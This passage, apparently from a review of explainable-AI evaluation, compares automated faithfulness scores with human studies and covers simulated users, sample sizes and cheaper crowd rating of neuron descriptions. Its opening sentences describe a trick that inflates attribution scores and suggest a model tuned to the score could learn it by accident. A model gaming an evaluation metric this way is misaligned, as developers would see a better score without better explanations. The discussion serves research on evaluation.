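This trick raised the comprehensiveness of one attribution method from 0.18 to 0.89. It raised the score of randomly chosen words from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that the best real method scored without it. Nobody has accused developers of using the trick deliberately, but a model tuned to score well could learn a milder version by accident, and its developers would see only the better score.

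### Later comparisons of heatmaps and counterfactuals

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) measured people's opinions, their abilities and seven automated scores in one experiment. They randomly assigned each of 166 people with degrees in information or communication technology to see heatmaps from one of three methods. For each of 12 kinds of object, participants saw three photographs with heatmaps. They then estimated how often the classifier gets that kind of object right, and judged which of six more photographs it had classified correctly.

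| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error when estimating the classifier's accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong judgements about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Satisfaction (out of 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Automated scores on which the method was best (of 7) | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Kares and colleagues found that people estimated the classifier's accuracy best with Grad-CAM, while guided backpropagation did better on the automated scores. Users' satisfaction did not differ significantly between the methods. They conclude that these automated scores can't replace user studies.

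The mismatch over the best method is weaker evidence than it looks, because with three methods, a score unrelated to the human results would pick a different winner two times out of three. The differences between methods in the human results were also small, and presentation may explain part of them. Grad-CAM's heatmaps lay over a clearly visible photograph, while LIME's photograph was faint and guided backpropagation had none. The original photographs appeared above the heatmaps in all three groups, which should have reduced the effect of presentation.

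Kares and colleagues also tested whether, within each method, people made better estimates for objects whose heatmaps scored better. Of 21 comparisons, 12 were statistically significant, but only five of those were in the expected direction. For example, better deletion scores were associated with better estimates for two of the methods, but better insertion scores were associated with worse estimates under LIME.

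These results are less certain than the significance tests suggest. Each automated score had only 12 values for each method, one per kind of object, however many people took part. The analysis allowed for differences between people but not between objects, and some objects may be harder to judge. Two of the scores are supposed to measure how concise a heatmap is, yet they ranked the three methods in opposite orders. The researchers may have read one of the scales backwards, which would change the number of unexpected results.

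*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on counterfactual explanations. In the study, 167 people rated a total of 85 counterfactuals about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, with about 24 people rating each one. They rated how accurate, understandable, plausible, detailed and satisfying each counterfactual was, and the researchers averaged these five ratings into an overall rating. The researchers then compared the overall rating with seven automated scores, such as how many features the counterfactual changes and how closely the altered case resembles real data.

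Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with the overall rating. This score measures whether the altered case lies closer to real examples of its new class than to examples of any other. Its correlation was 0.307, so it accounted for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The correlations for the other six scores were all between −0.1 and 0.1.

The correlations are larger within individual datasets than overall because they partly cancel out when combined. For mushrooms, people disliked counterfactuals that changed many features or changed them a lot, with significant correlations between −0.38 and −0.64. For obesity, most correlations were positive, and people seemed to prefer explanations that covered more of the factors that influenced the model's output. A developer who used the mushroom results to justify making fewer changes could easily make the obesity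 explanations worse.

Liedeker and colleagues then tested whether combinations of scores could predict the ratings. They measured success with

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions ÷ squared error of always guessing the average rating)

The researchers used all 127 combinations of the seven automated scores to predict the human results, with several kinds of predictive model. On their measure of accuracy, a perfect prediction gives 1, and a negative value means that guessing the average would have been better. Linear models averaged −1.25, and the best kind, random forests, averaged −0.47. For satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations, one combination of three scores reached 0.33. It would probably do worse on new explanations, because it was the best of 127 combinations tried on 25 explanations.

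The study had a good chance of detecting a correlation within a dataset only if it was large, around 0.5 or more. It is therefore strong evidence against using these scores as substitutes for human ratings, but it doesn't rule out weaker correlations.

### Experiments that change faithfulness deliberately

Baer and colleagues review three earlier experiments that compared correct explanations with plainly wrong ones. Wrong explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds with an AI's help. They also made people worse at recognising architectural styles, both with the AI and afterwards on their own, and the pattern was similar in an experiment with logic puzzles. Very bad explanations can therefore do harm, but the researchers measured how well people did the task, so the harm could have come from misplaced trust instead of a poorer understanding of the AI. Real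 attribution methods are also likely to differ less from each other than correct explanations differ from plainly wrong ones.

Baer and colleagues designed a task in which people had to rely almost entirely on the explanation. Each item was a jagged line on a graph, which a simulated AI assigned to class A or class B. The researchers had added a peak for class A or a dip for class B, which took up 15% of the line's length. The rest of the line varied randomly and had peaks and dips of similar size, so the added one was hard to spot. A heatmap marked the added peak or dip, but participants had to work out for themselves that a peak meant A and a dip meant B.

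The 200 participants each saw heatmaps at one of four levels of faithfulness. At 100%, the highlighted region matched the added peak or dip. At 85%, 70% and 55%, the researchers moved the region sideways until only that percentage of it overlapped the peak or dip. The heatmaps otherwise looked the same. Participants predicted the AI's answers for 20 practice lines, seeing its answer after each prediction, and then for 20 new lines without feedback. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

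| Faithfulness of the heatmaps | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Described the AI's rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

The result for the first step down, from 100% to 85%, was inconclusive. Baer and colleagues treated a fall of 0.10, or two more mistakes in 20, as large enough to matter. The measured fall was 0.066, with a 95% confidence interval running from a fall of 0.148 to a rise of 0.017, so the true effect could be zero or well over 0.10. This is the most troublesome gap in the results because real attribution methods could plausibly differ by this much.

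Larger losses of faithfulness clearly reduced accuracy, which was 0.146 lower at 70% and 0.165 lower at 55% than in the 100% group. Accuracy also fell significantly from 85% to 70%, by 0.081. From 70% to 55% it fell by only 0.019, and the data rule out a fall as large as 0.10.

Baer and colleagues interpret this plateau as a sign of a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make little difference. But people with the 70% heatmaps were already close to guessing, so their accuracy could not fall much further. A steady decline that stopped at the level of guessing would look much the same, and the first two steps down were similar in size. The experiment is good evidence that people needed quite faithful heatmaps for this task, but weak evidence for a sharp threshold.

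The averages also don't show the split between people who learned the task and people who didn't. With fully faithful heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly, while many others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% faithfulness, nobody scored above 75%. Lower faithfulness mainly reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse. A modest average improvement could therefore come from a large benefit to a few users and none to the rest.

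Participants who could predict the AI did not always describe its rule correctly. After the test, they wrote down the pattern they thought the AI used. Of the 23 people in the 100% group who predicted well, 12 named the peaks and dips, 9 named something else, such as the overall trend, and 2 reported no pattern. The 11 who did not name the peaks and dips may have learned to use the heatmap without understanding the rule, or they may have understood it but struggled to put it into words.

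In the 85% group, 17 people described the rule correctly, but only eight of them reached 80% accuracy. Perhaps the shifted heatmaps made a known rule harder to apply. Some short answers may also have counted as correct without showing much understanding, since a brief mention of "peaks" could be enough. The experiment had no group that knew the rule from the start, so the shifted heatmaps' effect on learning the rule can't be separated from their effect on applying it.

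People were poor judges of their own understanding. In the 100% group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. The share fell only to 40% and 37% in the two lowest groups, where hardly anyone could predict the AI much better than chance. Ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the heatmaps were fully faithful (0.28 to 0.43), but the correlations were mostly near zero otherwise. Users would therefore have been least able to report a problem in the groups where the heatmaps were misleading.

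No group worked without a heatmap, so we can't tell whether the 70% heatmaps were useless or worse than having no heatmap. The percentages are also specific to this experiment. They measure overlap with a region that is known in this experiment but not for a real model, and a deletion score of 0.13, for example, can't be converted into one of these percentages.

### Why weak correlations don't make faithfulness irrelevant

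In the experiment, faithfulness had a clear effect on understanding, but the comparisons of existing methods showed little relationship between the two, or a confusing one. These findings are compatible because a real effect can easily produce a weak correlation.

One reason for a weak correlation between automated scores and human results is that the explanations may all be about equally faithful. Suppose that each extra percentage point of faithfulness raises people's accuracy by half a point, and that other differences between the explanations cause accuracy to vary with a standard deviation of about 5 points. If the standard deviation of faithfulness is 20 points, its correlation with accuracy is 0.89. If it is only 2 points, the correlation is 0.20, although each point of faithfulness still raises accuracy by half a point. In the experiment by Kares and colleagues, the insertion scores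 of the three methods were all between 0.85 and 0.90. Human results can also vary little. The average ratings in the counterfactual study had a standard deviation of 0.22 on a four-point scale.

Measurement error also weakens correlations. If reliability is the share of variation in a measure that isn't random error, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the human result)

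Unreliable measurement lowers the correlation a study finds between automated scores and human results. If the true correlation were 0.6 and both measures had a reliability of 0.5, a study would find a correlation of 0.3 on average. Liedeker and colleagues found little agreement between individual raters, and only modest reliability after averaging their ratings.

The automated scores can also be poor measures. *DocXEval* (2026) compares faithfulness scores for models that interpret documents and reports that two of them, infidelity and monotonicity, did not correlate with any of the others. If two scores are uncorrelated, they can't both correlate above about 0.71 with the same human result. So at least some faithfulness scores must be poor predictors of how well people do, even if faithfulness itself is important.

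People can also succeed without the explanation. Anyone can check whether a photograph labelled "lorikeet" shows a colourful parrot, so a misleading heatmap may not lower their accuracy. Baer and colleagues chose jagged lines to prevent this. A task can also be so hard that no heatmap helps, as with the two foxes. If everyone performs at chance, faithfulness can't correlate with their accuracy. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of heatmap studies, lists several in which people performed at chance for some objects or attribution methods.

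Visual complexity could hide the effect of faithfulness on usefulness, or even make it appear reversed. Suppose the most faithful heatmaps are also speckled and hard to read, while the less faithful ones show a single clear blob. People might do better with the blobs, and the correlation between faithfulness and usefulness would be negative, even if making any one heatmap more faithful would make it more useful. This may have happened in the study by Colin and colleagues. To find out, researchers would have to compare heatmaps that look alike but differ in faithfulness.

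Finally, the effect of faithfulness on human results may not be linear. If faithfulness matters only up to some level, a study will find no effect when its explanations are all above that level, or when they are all too poor to be useful. In the experiment with the jagged lines, comparing only the 70% and 55% heatmaps would have suggested that faithfulness was unimportant.

These studies don't show that faithfulness scores predict usefulness. A developer who wants to replace a human study with a score needs evidence that the score correlates strongly with usefulness for that kind of explanation and task.

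### Disagreement about one property or two

When an automated score and a human result disagree, at least one is wrong if both were meant to measure the same thing. Otherwise, the difference may not need an explanation.

| Study | What the automated scores measured | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Biessmann and Refiano | The model's accuracy on the top-ranked pixels | Recognised emotions from the same pixels |
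| Nguyen and colleagues | Overlap with a box drawn by people | Judged whether a label was right |
| Colin and colleagues | The change in output after removing pixels | Predicted the model's outputs |
| Schuff and colleagues | Mainly the match with answers and facts that people chose | Rated answers and explanations |
| Kares and colleagues | Faithfulness, conciseness, stability and overlap with a box | Estimated the model's accuracy and gave opinions |
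| Liedeker and colleagues | Mainly the size and realism of the changes | Rated explanations |

Only the studies by Colin and colleagues and by Kares and colleagues compared a faithfulness score with a test of how well people could predict a model or its performance. The other studies tested something else, though they are often cited as evidence that faithfulness scores don't match human needs. In the counterfactual study, faithfulness hardly varied because every counterfactual changed the model's output as claimed. The box scores in the study by Nguyen and colleagues measure agreement with people, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

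Faithfulness and usefulness are different properties, so a method's scores for the two can differ and both be correct. For example, Guided backpropagation could score well for faithfulness and still help people less than Grad-CAM. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024) compares faithfulness scores with human ones, reaches a similar conclusion, and describes the two as complementary.

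Some automated scores are meant to indicate how well explanations work for people, and these scores fail if human results don't match them. Conciseness scores are the clearest example. Researchers usually want a heatmap with few highlighted regions, or a counterfactual with few changes, because they expect people to find it easier to understand. If people don't understand the concise versions better, the score loses most of its justification. The leaderboard score that Schuff and colleagues studied is similar, because its users assume that higher-scoring explanations are better for readers.

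Two human measures can also give different results. In the pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, people who were more satisfied with the practice session made smaller errors on the test (a correlation of −0.39), but satisfaction with the AI was almost unrelated to their errors (−0.07). If someone had compared an automated score only with satisfaction with the AI, the score would have looked useless even if it predicted test errors perfectly.

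Automated and human results can also match. In one study comparing methods for writing neuron descriptions, an automated score and crowd workers ranked the methods in the same order.

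## Screening by machine before testing with people

An automated score can help researchers decide which explanation methods to test with people, even when it can't replace a human study. Most human studies can test only a few methods, and Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) observe in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* that researchers often choose them because they are popular. In a staged design, researchers test many methods automatically, then test only the most promising ones with people.

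### The stages

Suppose an online retailer has ten explanation methods that might help its fraud analysts.

1. The researchers state the claim and the user, for example that an explanation will help professional analysts lose less money to fraud and blocked sales.
2. They reject methods that fail faithfulness tests, such as those whose heatmaps barely change when someone scrambles the model's weights.
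3. They check whether each remaining explanation carries information that is useful for the task.
4. They test the survivors on people in a simplified task.
5. They test the best one or two on working analysts with real transactions.

In the first stage, researchers decide what to measure, and Chen and Talwalkar recommend doing this with experts in the field. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) give separate measures for five purposes. They measure advice to rejected loan applicants by its average benefit across all applicants, counting zero for those who don't follow it. Advice worth £100 that 80% of applicants follow has an average benefit of £80, while advice worth £300 that only 20% follow has an average benefit of £60.

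The second stage should remove methods that clearly fail, not rank the rest. Baer and colleagues' experiment left open whether a modest loss of faithfulness matters to people, so a slightly lower score is a poor reason to drop a method. Moshkovitz and colleagues would also treat properties such as stability and brevity as hypotheses that researchers have to test against performance on a particular task. This stage is unnecessary if the claim isn't about the model. For example, the highlights that helped people match papers to reviewers were not meant to explain a model.

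At the third stage, the decision-theoretic ceiling sometimes shows that no explanation could help. When it doesn't, researchers can train a program to do the user's task with each explanation and measure how well the program performs.

### Simulated users

Chen and Johnson's team call this method SimEvals. For each kind of explanation, they train a separate machine-learning model, the agent, on the information a participant would see. The agent learns from examples with the correct answers, much as people do in a practice round, and then answers new questions. Its accuracy indicates how much the information helps predict the right answer.

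They tried this on three tasks:

- In forward simulation, the agent predicted a model's output for a person's census record. The human results came from Hase and Bansal's experiment.
- In counterfactual reasoning, the question was whether a model would predict a higher price for a piece of furniture if it were longer. Each item had its own pricing model, so the agent had to learn how to use the explanations and couldn't memorise one model.
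- In the data-error task, the question was whether someone had filled in missing ages in a model's training data with the average age. Each question covered up to 1,000 records, which people saw as scatter plots.

The team ran new human studies for the last two tasks, with 20 online workers in each explanation setting. Each worker answered 15 practice questions with feedback and 15 test questions without it.

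The explanations came from LIME and three other methods: SHAP, which divides a model's output among the input features; Anchors, which gives a rule that is enough to determine the output; and a GAM, a model simple enough to show each feature's contribution directly.

| Task | Explanation | Agent, least data | Agent, most data | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 94.2% | 100% | 81.9% ± 8.8 |
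| | Anchors | 89.2% | 93.7% | 75.8% ± 8.5 |
| | None | 82.3% | 88.7% | 70.7% ± 6.9 |
| Counterfactual reasoning | LIME | 92.9% | 99.7% | 69.4% ± 12.4 |
| | SHAP | 56.3% | 64.9% | 41.4% ± 6.1 |
| | GAM | 56.0% | 63.5% | 45.7% ± 7.2 |
| | None | 52.1% | 60.3% | 48.6% ± 5.6 |
| Data errors | SHAP | 63.2% | 100% | 67.4% ± 11.5 |
| | GAM | 64.8% | 100% | 64.4% ± 7.2 |
| | LIME | 55.2% | 75.9% | 48.0% ± 5.4 |
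| | Model's predictions only | 57.5% | 67.3% | 40.7% ± 5.2 |

"Least data" means 16 training examples in the first task, four in the second, and one record per question in the third. "Most data" means 1,000 of each.

With the most data, the explanations that helped the agents most also helped people most in all three tasks. In the furniture task, people did significantly better with LIME than with anything else. In the data-error task, they did significantly better with SHAP or a GAM than with LIME or the predictions alone. Tests with the agents also showed that ten records per question were too few for reliable detection, so the team gave people plots of 1,000 records.

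Agents often reached 100% accuracy, while no group of people averaged more than 82%. Chen and Johnson's team warns against using an agent's accuracy to predict human accuracy, and against relying on small differences between agents.

The weaker explanations did not always rank in the same order for agents and people either. In the furniture task, agents did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did worse, though not significantly. People with SHAP also scored below the 50% expected from guessing. In a pilot, several participants had assumed that a positive score for length meant a longer item would cost more, which doesn't follow. This misreading may have continued in the main study, but it can't explain every score below 50%, because people who saw only predictions in the data-error task also scored below that level. An agent learns from feedback to ignore a score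 that doesn't help, so SimEvals are poorly suited to finding explanations that mislead people.

The match in forward simulation is weaker than it looks. The agent received a LIME explanation for every test item, and each one included LIME's own estimate of the model's output. Hase and Bansal's participants saw explanations only for the examples they studied. When the agent received only LIME's feature weights, its accuracy after 16 examples fell from 94.2% to 86.3%, below the 89.2% it reached with Anchors. LIME moved ahead again only with 1,000 examples, although most of these differences are within the margin of error. LIME's clear advantage over Anchors in the agent's results therefore seems to come largely from the output estimates included in its explanations.

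### Later tests of simulated users

In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied SimEvals to the second experiment with fraud analysts. They trained each agent on 1,000 transactions and tested it on the 500 that the analysts had seen in the same condition. The table gives percent dollar regret, so lower is better.

| Information provided | Fraud model alone | Agent | Analysts |
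|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction and score | 13.3% | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.2% | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| With TreeSHAP | 10.9% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| With LIME | 16.4% | 10.3% | 11.6% |

Neither the agents nor the analysts did significantly better with an explanation than with the score alone. Martin and colleagues take this as early evidence for screening, since the researchers could have learned from the agents that the explanations might not help before taking up the analysts' time. But both studies may have found no significant difference because they were too small. The analysts did best without explanations, while the agents did third best of four without them. The conditions also used different transactions, and the fraud model's own regret ranged from 10.2% to 16.4% across them, even though it never sees the explanations. LIME may therefore have come last partly because its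 transactions were harder.

An agent in this task could do fairly well by copying the fraud model's score. Martin and colleagues checked for this and found that every agent beat the fraud model. The agents must have used something besides the score, but that could have been the transaction details rather than the explanations, because the agent without explanations improved too.

Other researchers have replaced the trained agent with a language model. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) used seven language models to repeat a human study of counterfactual and causal explanations, and reproduced most of its conclusions. *ConSim* (2025) describes such simulations as an approximation that can justify paying for a human study, not as a replacement for one.

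Kenny and colleagues tested 14 models on adaptations of five human studies. They asked only whether the models put the explanations in the same order as people did. The order can survive large errors. Let H₁ and H₂ be people's average scores with two explanations, and let e₁ and e₂ be the model's errors in estimating them. The model is certain to get the order right if

|e₁ − e₂| < |H₁ − H₂|

Suppose people score 64% with one explanation and 59% with another. A model that overestimates these scores by 10 and 12 points gets 74% and 71%, which keeps the explanations in the right order. If it overestimates them by 10 and 17 points, it gets 74% and 76% and reverses the order. Screening is therefore most reliable when the explanations differ greatly in how much they help people.

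The correlation between the models' rankings and people's averaged 0.65, ranging from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini. This is encouraging, but three of the five studies had only three conditions to rank. A random order of three items correlates positively with the right order half the time and is identical to it one time in six. The 14 models also probably learned from similar text, so they are not independent tests. On this evidence, any claim about people still needs human pilots of the shortlisted methods, which Kenny and colleagues treat as optional.

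### Controls for both stages

Accuracy can improve for reasons other than the content of the explanation. Four controls help separate the possible causes, and each works whether the reader is an agent or a person.

| Control | What the reader gets | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | The same task and the same model output | The reader would have done as well anyway |
| Random explanation | Highlights or scores assigned at random | Any highlighting would have helped |
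| Empty explanation | Text that looks like a reason but adds nothing | Having something to read was enough |
| Leaked label | Only the answer that the explanation might reveal | The explanation helped by giving the answer away |

Tests with people need the random and empty controls because the mere presence of an explanation can affect participants. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) cites a study in which meaningless numbers, offered as an explanation, led AI experts and non-experts to trust a system too much. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) describes an experiment in which buttons that did nothing made people feel more in control of their social media content.

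A study that compares real explanations with empty ones also needs a group that gets no explanation. If people do better with a real explanation than with an empty one, the reason may be that the empty text made them do worse.

The leaked-label control matters most when the reader has to predict the model's output. Without it, scores can be misleading, as in the experiment where simulators did best with explanations that simply named the class. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* trains its simulated readers only on input attributions, partly because written explanations can reveal the label. In a decision task where everyone sees the model's output, the label isn't hidden, so explanations can't leak it.

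Running all four controls on an agent takes few resources, but in a human study each control needs its own group of participants. It therefore makes sense to choose the controls that fit the explanation when testing with people, such as random highlights for a heatmap and empty text for a written reason.

### How many people a study needs

For two equal groups, the usual approximation is

people per group = 2 × SD² × (1.645 + 0.842)² ÷ difference²

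SD is the standard deviation of people's scores. The 1.645 limits false positives to 5% in a one-tailed test, which can detect a difference in only one direction. The 0.842 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power).

Baer and colleagues planned for a standard deviation of 0.173, the value for accuracies spread evenly between 35% and 95%. Detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points then takes

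2 × 0.173² × 2.487² ÷ 0.086² ≈ 50 people per group

Detecting half that difference, 4.3 points, takes about 200 people per group, because halving the difference quadruples the number needed. With 20 people per group, as in the new SimEvals studies, a difference has to be about 14 points to be detected.

The actual spread of results can be wider than planned. In Baer and colleagues' two most faithful conditions, the standard deviations were 0.237 and 0.179, so detecting a difference of 8.6 points would have taken about 74 people in each condition. With 51 in each, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more, which helps explain why the measured difference of 6.6 points was inconclusive.

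Suppose the retailer can recruit 600 people for a simplified task. Comparing all ten methods with a group that gets no explanations leaves about 55 people per group, enough to detect a difference of roughly 8 points. If screening leaves two methods, each of the three groups has 200 people and the study can detect a difference of 4.3 points. Screening helps much less if eight of the ten methods pass.

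Testing fewer methods also reduces false positives. If none of the ten methods works, ten separate comparisons at the 5% level have up to a 40% chance of producing at least one apparent success. The standard correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With this correction, detecting a difference of 8.6 points takes about 95 people per group for ten methods and 64 for two. The full study would need about 1,045 people and the screened one 192.

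A pilot is the best way to find out how much people's results will vary. *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (2023) used pilots and a simulation to settle on 55 people in each of five conditions, enough to detect a difference of 10 points. Based on the results for six conditions in *OpenHEXAI* (2024), a study would need 154 people with one dataset and 22,395 with another, and the second number is large enough to be a good reason to choose another task.

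### Showing that a difference is too small to matter

Researchers may also want to show that a simple or easily produced explanation is nearly as good as a complicated one. They can do this with a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data rule out a loss larger than a margin they chose in advance. An ordinary test for a difference can't show this, because a small study can easily miss a real one.

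Baer and colleagues' margin was 10 percentage points. The test statistic is

(margin − measured loss) ÷ standard error of the loss

and a value above about 1.65 rules out a loss as large as the margin. When faithfulness fell from 70% to 55%, accuracy fell by 1.9 points with a standard error of 2.6. The result is (10 − 1.9) ÷ 2.6 = 3.1, so a 10-point loss is very unlikely. For the fall from 100% to 85%, it is (10 − 6.6) ÷ 4.2 = 0.8, which rules out nothing.

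Using this test together with an ordinary one gives four possible outcomes:

| Significant loss? | Loss of 10 points ruled out? | Conclusion | Change in faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | There is a loss, and it may be large | 100% to 70% |
| Yes | Yes | There is a loss, but it is small | None in this study |
| No | Yes | Any loss is too small to matter | 70% to 55% |
| No | No | Inconclusive | 100% to 85% |

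The margin should reflect how serious a mistake would be. Two extra errors in 20 may be tolerable in film recommendations but not in diagnosis. A stricter margin requires more participants. With Baer and colleagues' planned standard deviation and no true difference, 50 people per group give an 89% chance of ruling out a 10-point loss, while an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point loss takes about 150 per group.

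Two useless explanations will also pass the test when compared with each other. The study therefore needs a group that sees no explanations, to show that the better-established explanation helps.

### What screening can throw away

A screen can reject an explanation that people would have found useful, sometimes because of the agent used. When Chen and Johnson's team replaced their neural network with a different type of model in the furniture task, LIME scored 48% after 16 training examples, no better than the other explanations, but 99.6% after 64. In the data-error task, changing how the network combined the records cut its accuracy with SHAP from 99.8% to 57.9%, and the network needed 4.5 times as much data to recover. Before rejecting a method, researchers should therefore try more than one type of agent and check that more data doesn't change the result.

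The agent may also already have the information that the explanation helps people find. For example, highlighting the matching passages in two long documents could help a person in a hurry a great deal, but it may add nothing for a program that can read every word of both.

Hiding part of the input from the agent reduces this problem. Martin and colleagues retrained their fraud agents without the transaction details, leaving only the score and the explanation. Regret hardly changed with TreeInterpreter (7.2% compared with 7.1%) but rose from 10.3% to 15.2% with LIME. TreeInterpreter's six features therefore seem to summarise the 112 in the full transaction well enough for the agent. The original screen could not have shown this. Such a summary might save analysts time, though nobody has tested it with them.

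Automated scores with no proven link to the task are even riskier. For example, screening with the counterfactual scores that Liedeker and colleagues tested could remove the explanations that people prefer.

How much these mistakes matter depends on the goal. Suppose two of the ten methods help, and the screen independently keeps each useful method 80% of the time. At least one passes 96% of the time, but both pass only 64% of the time. Such a screen is adequate for finding a method that works, but not for finding the best one. Researchers could estimate how often a rejection is wrong by including one randomly chosen reject in each human study and combining the results over many studies, since a single reject provides little evidence.

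### How practitioners combine the two

In *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners about evaluating written explanations. Five worked at large technology companies and four at universities. Three of the nine had not evaluated explanations directly and drew on similar work, such as judging summaries or translations.

All nine said automated judges were becoming popular. Those in industry almost always used them for open-ended text, because they needed results quickly and collecting human judgements was often impractical. The academics were more willing to involve people. One professor described collecting human annotations for a small part of the data and comparing them with automated scores for the larger dataset.

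People also check individual examples, but not systematically. One participant said they usually look at a sample, "which is not very satisfactory". The scores can help people choose that sample, for instance by flagging explanations that score low. Another participant trusted a score if it agreed with their own judgement.

Checking only low-scoring explanations would miss some serious failures. In one of Hossain and colleagues' examples, a model wrongly described the relationship between a cow and a sheep as symbiotic, but its explanation received a perfect score on one measure because it mentioned both animals. A reviewer should also look at some high-scoring explanations and at cases where the measures disagree.

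Hossain and colleagues built a tool to make such cases easier to find and tested it with 16 people. Participants flagged an average of 2.4 possible problems in ten minutes when using the tool and 1.7 when using a spreadsheet-style display (p = 0.04). Nobody independently checked whether the flagged problems were real.

Unlike the staged design, the practices described in these interviews mostly use people to check whether the automated judge is right about an explanation's quality. No participant described testing whether the explanation helps its intended user. Checking the judge is reasonable for a claim about factual accuracy, which five of the nine named as a useful measure, but it provides no evidence that the explanation is useful.

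## Combining human and automated judgements in one estimate

The professor who had people annotate a small part of the data used their annotations to check the automated scores. Combining the two sets of judgements can also produce a single estimate that is more precise than the human ratings alone and less biased than the automated ones. Researchers can use a model to choose which items people rate, use human ratings to correct the average of a model's scores, or train a new score on human ratings and apply it to unrated explanations.

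### Letting a model choose what people rate

A neuron's description, such as "lizard", is accurate if the neuron is more active on pictures of lizards than on other pictures. Correlation measures this well, and computing the neuron's activity costs almost nothing, but finding out which pictures contain a lizard is expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* estimates that three online raters for each of 50,000 pictures would cost about $600 for one description, and that a study of a few thousand neurons could cost about $1 million.

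Rating a small random sample doesn't solve the problem, because most concepts are rare. If 50 of the 50,000 pictures contain a lizard, a random sample of 180 has an 84% chance of containing none, in which case the correlation can't be estimated.

The researchers use importance sampling, which means drawing the informative pictures more often and then giving each of them less weight. Let a(x) be the neuron's activity on picture x, and let c(x) be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't, with both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is the average of a(x) × c(x) over all the pictures. Random error is smallest when the chance of drawing a picture is proportional to the size of its contribution:

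ideal chance of drawing x ∝ |a(x) × c(x)|

Nobody knows c(x) before the study, so the researchers use a guess from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a piece of text fits a picture. They then mix the result with ordinary random sampling:

q(x) = 0.8 × (chance based on SigLIP's guess) + 0.2 × p(x)

where p(x) is 1 in 50,000. Each rated picture gets a weight of p(x) ÷ q(x). A picture with 50 times its ordinary chance of selection therefore counts one-fiftieth as much, which stops the extra lizards from inflating the correlation. The random part gives every picture at least a fifth of its ordinary chance, so people can still find lizards that SigLIP missed.

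SigLIP's mistakes at this stage make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. The paper's supplement reports a simulation on about 2,000 neurons, with 180 pictures for each. Where SigLIP recognised the concept almost perfectly, the estimated correlation was off by 9% on average, compared with 68% for random sampling. Where SigLIP was close to guessing, the error was 27% with either method. The method therefore helps most with concepts a model already recognises, where human raters are least needed.

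### Allowing for raters' mistakes

In the study's test with paid online raters, about 23% of their answers were wrong. At that error rate, most pictures marked as showing a rare concept would not show it. One rater labelling all 50,000 pictures would correctly mark about 38 of the 50 lizard pictures, but would also mark about 11,500 pictures that have no lizard. Taking the majority of three raters would still leave about 6,700 pictures wrongly marked as having one.

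Bayes' rule allows for this by combining the ratings with how likely the concept was to be present in the first place. Suppose each rater is wrong with probability η, and k of m raters answer "yes". If π is the prior probability that the concept is present, then

probability present = πA ÷ (πA + (1 − π)B)

A = (1 − η)^k × η^(m − k)

B = η^k × (1 − η)^(m − k)

If the prior probability that a picture shows a lizard is 5%, two "yes" answers out of three raise it to only 15%, and three out of three raise it to 66%. A majority vote would treat both pictures as certain to show a lizard.

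The prior can also come from SigLIP, in which case the result combines human and automated judgement. If SigLIP gives a picture a 50% chance of containing a lizard, two "yes" answers out of three raise this to 77%. But if SigLIP's estimate is 1%, even three "yes" answers raise it to only 27%. A mistaken prior can therefore bias the result, unlike a mistake in choosing the pictures.

Choosing which pictures to rate reduced the number needed by a factor of about 13, and the Bayesian method reduced the number of ratings per picture by a factor of about 3. Together they made the evaluation about 40 times cheaper, reducing the cost of testing 1,000 descriptions from about $90,000 to $2,160. An earlier preprint, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), had reported factors of about 30 for pictures and 5 for ratings, or about 150 overall.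 Its test with real raters covered only five neurons with clear concepts, and the raters were wrong only 13% of the time. The later test is the better guide because it covered ten neurons, though it also favoured unambiguous concepts. Savings would probably be smaller for vague descriptions.

The cheaper study is also not very precise about any one neuron. The researchers chose to use 180 pictures and three raters, and expected the estimated correlation to be off by about 20% with SigLIP's prior and 25% without it. This error matters less when they average over 100 neurons to compare methods.

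In their tests, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 100 human ratings per neuron combined with SigLIP's prior, or 800 ratings per neuron without it. The researchers recommend automated scoring for anyone who can't afford more than 100 ratings per neuron, human ratings combined with SigLIP's prior for 100 to 1,000, and human ratings without the prior above that.

### Did people and SigLIP rank the methods alike?

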